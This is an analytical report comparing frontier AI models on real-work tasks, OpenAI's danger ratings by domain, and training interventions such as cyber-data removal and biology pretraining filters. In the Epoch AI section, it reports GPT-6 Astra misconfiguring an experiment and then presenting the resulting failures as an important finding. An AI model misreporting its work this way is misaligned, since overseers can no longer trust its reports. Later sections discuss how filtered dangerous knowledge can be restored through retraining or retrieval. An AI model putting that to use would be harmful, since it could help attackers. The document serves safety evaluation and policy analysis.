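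### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on something closer to a real job. It gave them 11 tasks based on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A model's score was the share of the rubric that its work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

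In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied, both averaging 65% on the rubric. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models produced. The rubric items they satisfied may have been the easier ones, so 65% doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

One of Astra's mistakes would be particularly bad if it were doing research unsupervised. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A checker that tested only whether the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed the work.

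Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, though the two were roughly tied on the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

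OpenAI's newer model had a higher ECI than its predecessor but the same average score on Epoch AI's tasks. If the tasks and grading were similar in both rounds, OpenAI's gain in general capability brought little or no improvement in this kind of work, while Anthropic's brought a lot.

The make-up of the index helps explain how this could happen. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the scores of the previous pair of models:

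| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

A model can raise its general score by improving at mathematics, which probably does little to help it design a chart or notice a badly planned experiment.

A gap of 17 points is probably too large to be luck, even with only 11 tasks. Suppose the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference would be 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. Two equally good models would then rarely end up 17 points apart.

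The more serious limitation is that all the tasks come from one small research organisation, which also wrote the standard and graded the work by hand. No model passed any task, but this is partly because of how Epoch AI chose them. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

The company that leads varies between other tests of professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 did this on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. This supports the idea that Anthropic's models are better at finishing a job, though Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.5.

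But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though it criticised the model's software engineering. GDPx is a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. Epoch AI's result is therefore good evidence that two models with equal general scores can differ greatly at a particular job, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's models are more autonomous in general.

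### OpenAI's research tasks

There is just as much variation within AI research at a single company. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
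|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. That 54-percentage-point difference is about three times the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, though the two tests measure success differently. A single threshold for "AI research" would have to cover both types of work.

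These rates are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest. With a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1, a model should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks, twice OpenAI's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length that models complete 80% of the time. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

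Naam is probably right about the level. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the company's code. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

The growth rates are much closer, however. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, using a task near the middle of each band to represent it, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That horizon doubles about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's. Naam argues that OpenAI's growth between June and October was dramatically slower than the forecasts predict, but that comparison uses 80% reliability, not 50%. Each month's curve rests on only two points, but the results suggest that AI performance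 on real research is improving, though it lags behind the benchmarks.

The distance is uncertain because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. An agent that needs one brief correction also hasn't finished the task unaided, even if it has saved its user hours of work.

This also explains how AI could greatly speed up research while failing Epoch AI's standard. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the three-hour tasks a researcher gives it, and checking each attempt takes 20 minutes. Over ten tasks, the researcher spends 200 minutes checking and saves 15 hours of work. The agent is still a poor replacement for the researcher, who has to choose the tasks and recognise the failures.

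METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the overall effect may already be large. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

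Outsiders can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also doesn't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in automating research, because a company's overall pace is a different quantity from its agents' success rate on individual tasks.

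### Whether autonomy underlies the other domains

Autonomy may be part of what makes AI capabilities in biology and cybersecurity dangerous, though developers' policies usually list it alongside them. A complete cyberattack takes a long series of steps, and a model that often loses track of them won't finish the attack, even with extensive knowledge of software flaws.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If each step has the same chance of success and a single failure ends the attack, small gains in reliability make a big difference:

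| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real models can retry a failed step, so the true relationship is less steep. But the calculation shows how a model could go from rarely finishing an attack to usually finishing it without learning new hacking techniques. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

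Some biology tasks depend on autonomy in the same way. On SecureBio's agentic tasks, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the science but made simple mistakes with its tools, which more training on long tasks should reduce. The Virology Capabilities Test, by contrast, only requires a model to answer questions, and GPT-6 Astra improved greatly at hacking but only slightly on this test. If autonomy drove all of these capabilities, virology troubleshooting should have improved more.

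Autonomy also seems to be at least two abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts but was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's office and research tasks. An attacker gets clear feedback, since a password either works or doesn't, and a model can keep trying. Hacking therefore depends mostly on persistence at tasks with checkable results, which is the ability METR's horizon measures best.

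Inventing a new biological threat probably depends more on judgement. The experts who worked with GPT-6.2 Astra found that it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats, much as METR's models failed to design a useful evaluation. Nobody has shown that the two weaknesses have the same cause. If they do, a sudden improvement in research judgement would be a good reason to retest a model for the higher biology thresholds, even if its time horizon had barely changed. A much longer time horizon would be a better reason to retest its hacking ability.

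Faster AI research could also give the next model hacking and biology abilities sooner. How much sooner it gains each would still depend on what the developer trains it to do.

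## OpenAI's danger ratings, domain by domain, from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI decides when to act on test scores by comparing them with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is OpenAI's name for AI research ability. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

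OpenAI's models reached four of these six levels between July 2025 and November 2026:

| Level | First model | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Precaution |
| High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Probably a precaution |
| Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Finding, after a warning in August |
| High in AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Finding |

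OpenAI first rated biology High about seven months before it gave cybersecurity the same rating. It raised cybersecurity to Critical after another seven months. Biology was still at High in November 2026, sixteen months after its first rating.

The dates of OpenAI's danger ratings depend not only on what its models could do, but also on where OpenAI set each level and how much evidence it wanted before announcing that a model had reached it. The order of the ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that the models became dangerous in biology first, then in hacking, and then in AI research.

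### Precautions and findings

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and other software for users, its biology rating as a precaution, and did the same for GPT-5 three weeks later. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

The rating was still a precaution in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's results on four tests of laboratory skill, with pass marks based on how well human experts did:

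| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but passed the one on hands-on knowledge only after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Its raw score amounts to 38 right answers out of 60, and it refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct to get the highest score the model could have earned. Excluding them, as SecureBio does, would give 86%, which is also a pass. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, and says that studies of novices in real laboratories may still change the rating.

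The pass mark for VCT is too low to explain when OpenAI first rated a model High in biology. OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% in SecureBio's testing by April 2025, three months before that rating. OpenAI evidently weighed several kinds of evidence, and it could reasonably have reached the same judgement a few months earlier or later.

OpenAI dates its first High rating in cybersecurity to February 2026 but doesn't name the model. It was almost certainly GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from that month. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools for work, describes the cyber safeguards on the later GPT-5.4 Thinking as an extension of the ones OpenAI developed for GPT-5.3-Codex. The rating was probably a precaution, because OpenAI writes that it "treated" the February model as High, the same word it uses for its precautionary biology ratings.

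OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity was a precaution on August 7, but OpenAI had confirmed it by September 1, after Astra broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. The biology rating was still precautionary after fourteen months, probably because hacking is much easier to test. OpenAI can check whether a model breaks into a real browser in a sealed laboratory, but it can't ask a novice to make a biological weapon, so it has to rely on quizzes and other indirect tests. Domains that are hard to test are likely to get precautionary ratings early and keep them for a long time.

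OpenAI's rating for AI self-improvement rose from below High to High in eleven weeks. In early September, GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but OpenAI still rated it below High. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI evidently requires more than this for a High rating. By then, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.

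OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI is "deploying externally" that meets the High threshold for self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The public learned of this level in November, but an unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier.

Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work also did not show this rise, with both Astra models averaging 65%. The results may differ because software could check the results of nearly all the jobs in OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra, such as finding bugs, speeding up code for OpenAI's own chips and training small models.

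### What the levels mean

OpenAI defines each level separately:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
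| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

The biology definitions and the definition of Critical in cybersecurity come from the GPT-6 Astra card. The others come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

Some of these levels are harder to reach than others. A model can reach High in biology by being useful to a beginner, but to reach High in self-improvement it has to be as useful as a professional engineer. To reach Critical in cybersecurity, it has to defeat the defences of software that expert security teams maintain. If OpenAI had set its first biology level at helping an expert, none of its models would have reached it by November 2026, and cybersecurity would top the dated table.

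The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. A Critical rating in cybersecurity requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI has to decide what counts as "many" and "hardened". Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, although the model found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. A stricter reading could have kept Astra at High. OpenAI's more cautious reading was also more sensible, because Astra had already broken into a browser and an operating system.

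Even if the levels were clear, the order in which OpenAI's models reached them would not show that the abilities developed separately. A single general ability governing all three domains could produce the same order. For example, if High in biology required 40 points of that ability, High in cybersecurity 55, Critical in cybersecurity 75 and High in self-improvement 85, then as the ability rose, the models would have reached the levels in the order they did, though no domain was ever ahead of another.

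There is better evidence in what happened to biology while cybersecurity moved from High to Critical. OpenAI has a separate set of tests for Critical in biology, which ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. It ran three of them on both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was High in cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra, which was Critical:

| What the model has to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold |
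|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How bat coronaviruses interact with animal cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra did clearly better on one test and about the same on the other two. It also missed the threshold on a fourth test, about the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based most of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so the distance to the threshold may not mean much, but the comparison between the two models doesn't depend on it.

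SecureBio's results for the same pair were similar. Astra scored 65.9% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 61.6% on World Class Bio, while Sol scored 66.5% and 67.6%. Astra improved much more at rebuilding published biological AI tools, which mostly tests long, careful work with software. It recovered 83% of the original performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. So as OpenAI's models reached Critical in hacking, they also got better at agentic work in biology but gained little or nothing in biological knowledge and prediction. Astra's small rise on VCT fits this pattern.

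The pattern continued with GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz notes that it scored slightly lower on the tests for High and slightly higher overall on the tests for Critical. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology, but isn't sure.

### Why GPT-6.2 Sol has a different rating

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work, although GPT-5.6 Sol had been its family's flagship. OpenAI rates both new models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but it rates only Astra High in self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported.

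Astra may be somewhat better than Sol at everything, with the self-improvement threshold the only one that falls between them. That would explain this more simply than if self-improvement were a separate ability that OpenAI gave to only one of the models. On the invented scale above, Astra might be at 88 and Sol at 82. Both would be past the 75 points needed for Critical in cybersecurity, but only Astra would be past the 85 needed for High in self-improvement.

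The matching ratings don't show that the two models are equally good at hacking either, since each level covers a wide range. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in that family High in both biology and cybersecurity, from the flagship Sol to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Sol and the mid-priced Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but neither could carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on its own, so both stayed below Critical. Ratings are useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but they are a crude way to compare models.

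The ratings show how quickly a dangerous ability can spread from a company's flagship model to its everyday ones. In early September, OpenAI had released only one model rated Critical, its flagship Astra, with heavy restrictions. By mid-November, its everyday model had the same rating. A halt in response to the Critical rating that covered only Astra would have missed a cheaper model with much of the same ability.

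### The other developers' ratings

The other leading companies have their own policies, and some don't rate their models at all. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, compared what the companies had published about their flagship models by late 2025:

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Tested against the thresholds for ASL-3 and ASL-4 | Tested, with no formal threshold | Tested against formal thresholds |
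| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | High | Monitored, not rated High | Monitored, not rated High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below level 1 and below its alert | Below level 1 but past its alert | Below level 1 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Tested, no rating | Tested, no rating | No tests mentioned |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Tested, no rating | Tested, no rating | No tests mentioned |

For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of testing in cybersecurity or AI research.

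Anthropic was the first of these companies to report a possible danger in biology. In May 2025, two months before ChatGPT agent, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Like OpenAI, it did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. Google issued an early formal warning in cybersecurity, the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI appears to have been the first to rate a model at a full cybersecurity danger level, in February 2026. OpenAI's November rating is the clearest declaration of danger so far in the AI research domain.

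In 2026, Anthropic rated the danger from Claude Opus 5.5 higher in biology than in cybersecurity or autonomy, and treated the model as past the CB-1 threshold. xAI published less, but concluded that Grok 4.20 was not beyond the frontier in cybersecurity.

The first company to declare a level isn't necessarily the first to have the ability. OpenAI rated a model High in cybersecurity two months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview took the lead in hacking. Anthropic's policy in late 2025 had no formal cyber threshold, so someone who followed only the official levels could have missed the largest jump in capability that spring.

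### Why the labels don't form one scale

OpenAI's High, Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google's "critical capability level" sound like three names for the same thing, but they describe different kinds of thing.

OpenAI's High rating is a level of ability in one category, while Anthropic's AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of safeguards. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 when a model might have crossed a threshold in any domain that has one, so the label alone doesn't show which domain was responsible. For Claude Opus 4 it was weapons, so comparing that model's ASL-3 with "High in cybersecurity" would mean comparing a response to a biology risk with a hacking ability.

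A critical capability level is the degree of ability at which Google thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google's first level for biology covers substantial help for people with few resources. This is much closer to OpenAI's High, so the term isn't equivalent to OpenAI's Critical despite the similar name. Google also sets an alert below each level to give warning before a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework has no such alert, although its August statement that it could not rule out Critical served a similar purpose.

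Meta and OpenAI respond differently to risk ratings with the same names. Under the framework that Meta published in February 2025, the company would not release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a "critical" one. OpenAI's policy calls for stronger protections on a Critical model, not a halt. OpenAI has sold models rated High since 2025 and one rated Critical since September 2026, with safeguards that it considers sufficient.

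The labels can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on VCT in SecureBio's testing, above the 31% that OpenAI uses as its pass mark, yet Google placed it below even the alert for biology. Google had used a version of the test with one right answer per question, which is easier to score, along with other tests and its own experts' opinions. Google may well have been right about the model, but OpenAI took precautions when it had similar evidence about its own models.

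The labels point the other way in cybersecurity. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold and GPT-5 had no elevated rating, so Google appeared closer than OpenAI to dangerous capabilities. This was probably because Google's alert was set to trigger at a lower level of capability. Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, completed no attacks on CyScenarioBench, while OpenAI had a model rated Critical within a year.

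## Changing the training for one domain: Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-Rosalind-6

Cases where a developer changed the training itself are more useful than rankings and danger ratings for explaining why one company's model is better at hacking than another's. Rankings and ratings can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in size, data, training tasks and almost everything else. If two versions of a model differ only in what they learned about one domain, the difference between their scores is a fair estimate of that material's effect. Moonshot came close to this comparison in cybersecurity with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and researchers have made it for dangerous biology with much smaller models. By contrast, OpenAI has given some models extra training in biology or hacking.

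### What Moonshot took out

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the open-weight model that AISI found about as good as Claude Mythos 5 on its newer cyber ranges. It would probably have done better still if Moonshot hadn't weakened it on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot also had a version trained without these cuts, and it gave both versions its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

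| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro can be compared directly, as long as Moonshot kept the rest of their training the same. The loss of 9.5 points doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

Kimi K3 differs from both versions in much more than its cyber material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, including RL in hundreds of domains at once, and reports gains in every domain. The released model's improvement over K3 therefore reflects everything Moonshot added except the cyberattack material. Comparing the released model with K3 helps estimate how much better at hacking the model would have become without that material.

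Without the cuts, the score rose by 57.2 points. With them, it rose by 47.7, so 83% of the gain survived. This slightly overstates the share, because a model that already solves 80% of the tasks has little room left to improve. Log-odds allow for the ceiling. For a score *p*, they are:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

K3's score comes to −0.69, the released model's to 1.45 and the uncut version's to 2.25. On this scale, 73% of the gain survived.

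On either scale, most of the improvement in hacking didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. This fits Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general improvements.

That quarter of the gain, 9.5 points, is only what the model lost when Moonshot took out the cyberattack material and kept everything else. If Moonshot had given K3 only that material, its score might have risen by far more, because two kinds of training can teach some of the same things. The 9.5-point figure is still the right one for judging a halt that stops cybersecurity training and lets all other training continue.

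### Other explanations for the gain that survived

K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also concluded that the two models share a base of 2.8 trillion parameters and differ mainly in post-training. So the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks during pretraining, and Moonshot's cuts could only affect later training. The additional RL may only have taught the model to make better use of facts it already had. A model that had never read about cyberattacks might have scored far below 81%.

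Cyberattack material is also hard to separate from ordinary coding material. A task that asks a model to repair a memory error teaches it how memory errors work, and a developer that removed every such task would be left with a poor coding model. Moonshot evidently didn't remove them all, since the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

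Some of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill might have come from other companies' models through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. If K3.1 Pro was also trained on another model's outputs, it could have learned hacking from transcripts that looked like ordinary programming, which a filter for cyberattack material would have missed.

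Distillation from Fable would probably teach much more coding than hacking, though, because Fable's safeguards block many cybersecurity requests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind American models at exploiting flaws. The accusation is also about K3, which scored 33.3%, so the alleged distillation can't by itself explain the later jump.

On Moonshot's internal test of long programming jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%. In log-odds, this gain is only about a tenth of the released model's gain at hacking. On the curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, a change in log-odds equals the benchmark's slope multiplied by the change in capability. If a single capability explained both gains, the hacking test's slope would have to be about ten times the coding test's. Epoch AI's two example benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have slopes that differ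 by a factor of less than three.

It therefore seems unlikely that the hacking score rose only because the model got better at the kind of coding Moonshot measured. Something else in the new training may have helped with hacking in particular, such as defensive security work that wasn't cut. Or K3 may have scored low for a reason that had little to do with ability, such as refusing some of the tasks.

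The effect of the cuts is uncertain too. If the test had 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two versions would be about 5 points, and the true loss could range from almost nothing to nearly 20 points. Between roughly two-thirds and all of the gain would then remain.

The cuts did little to limit what an attacker can download, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash was already better at exploiting flaws than the weakened Kimi, according to Moonshot's own figures.

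### Filtering dangerous biology before training

Researchers have tested a more thorough kind of removal in biology, which is to filter the data before pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's size. They trained each one on 550 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process.

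To build the filter, the researchers had another language model read about 15,000 scientific papers on hazardous topics and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, they had a list of 6,178 terms. A program then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strongest filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that contained more scientific text. A milder filter sent the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the ones that looked harmless. Each filter added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

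O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the quiz that Ren and colleagues had used. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this quiz, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model never saw the options side by side and they checked which answer it gave the highest probability.

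| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | |

On the harder version, the filtered model did no better than guessing, so the filter removed all measurable knowledge. When the model could compare the options, filtering removed about 42% of its advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage was probably skill at multiple-choice tests, since seeing the options helps a model eliminate unlikely ones.

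Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. The average score fell by half a point with the strongest filter but rose by nearly two points with one of the milder ones, so the differences were probably mostly noise. This comparison is much better controlled than any in the companies' benchmark tables, because the models had the same design and amount of training. It is strong evidence that a developer can lower one kind of dangerous ability without lowering the rest.

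Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall much. If guessing scores 25%, the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, so this experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows a great deal.

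Results so far suggest that filtering works better on larger models, even though they might be expected to work out more of the missing facts from everything else they have read. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced the unwanted ability by the same amount with less harm to the wanted ones. Across models whose training compute differed by a factor of about a hundred, filtering became more effective as compute grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered one to become equally good at the filtered subject. But even these models were over a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3, and the trend might not continue that far.

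### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the other safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

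That is an impressive improvement, but 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good data, and note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Nobody knows how much effort it would take to collect truly dangerous material, or how well a model would learn from it.

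A simpler way to restore the knowledge is to give the model text that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models then did well, because they could read and use facts they had never learned. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with access to the relevant text.

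This matters more now than it did in 2025, because current models routinely search the web while they work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model may not add much. Their argument is reasonable for looking up a single fact, but less convincing when a task requires someone to find thirty papers, judge which are right and apply them to a failed experiment.

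Developers already filter their pretraining data to some extent. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reports hints of similar filtering for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. If some filter heavily and others don't, part of the difference between their models' biology scores comes from this choice, and outsiders can't tell how much.

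### GPT-Rosalind and extra training in biology

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for life-science research, available only to organisations that OpenAI has approved. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as GPT-5.5 with further training. The two models are therefore natural to compare, although more has been published about one than the other.

In biology, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) lists improvements in scientific reasoning, medicinal chemistry, genomics and help with laboratory work. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.5 and used 31% fewer tokens on genomics tasks, so a laboratory could do about 45% more genomics work with the same number of tokens. This efficiency is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the model knows anything GPT-5.5 doesn't. The update also added plugins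 that connect researchers to more than 50 scientific databases, so some of the benefit comes from looking facts up.

OpenAI considers GPT-Rosalind-6's capabilities outside biology "comparable to GPT-5.5", so the card gives no separate results for them. If OpenAI is right, the extra biology training changed the model's abilities in biology but left those in hacking and AI research roughly the same. The claim is plausible, but it is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI offers it as a reason not to publish test results.

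OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on October 30, covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as biology. Its eight biology tests closely match the ones OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, with four on laboratory skill and knowledge and four on predicting the results of experiments. The prediction tests are the best ones for detecting an effect of specialised training, because the general progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised scores on them so little.

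GPT-Rosalind-6 probably also inherited many of its abilities from its base model. Its name suggests that OpenAI built it from GPT-6 Astra, as it built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5. If so, a model for drug discovery started with the abilities of a model that OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity. Training a model further in biology doesn't remove its hacking skills, so a specialised model can be dangerous in a domain unrelated to its purpose.

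### Training for coding and training for hacking

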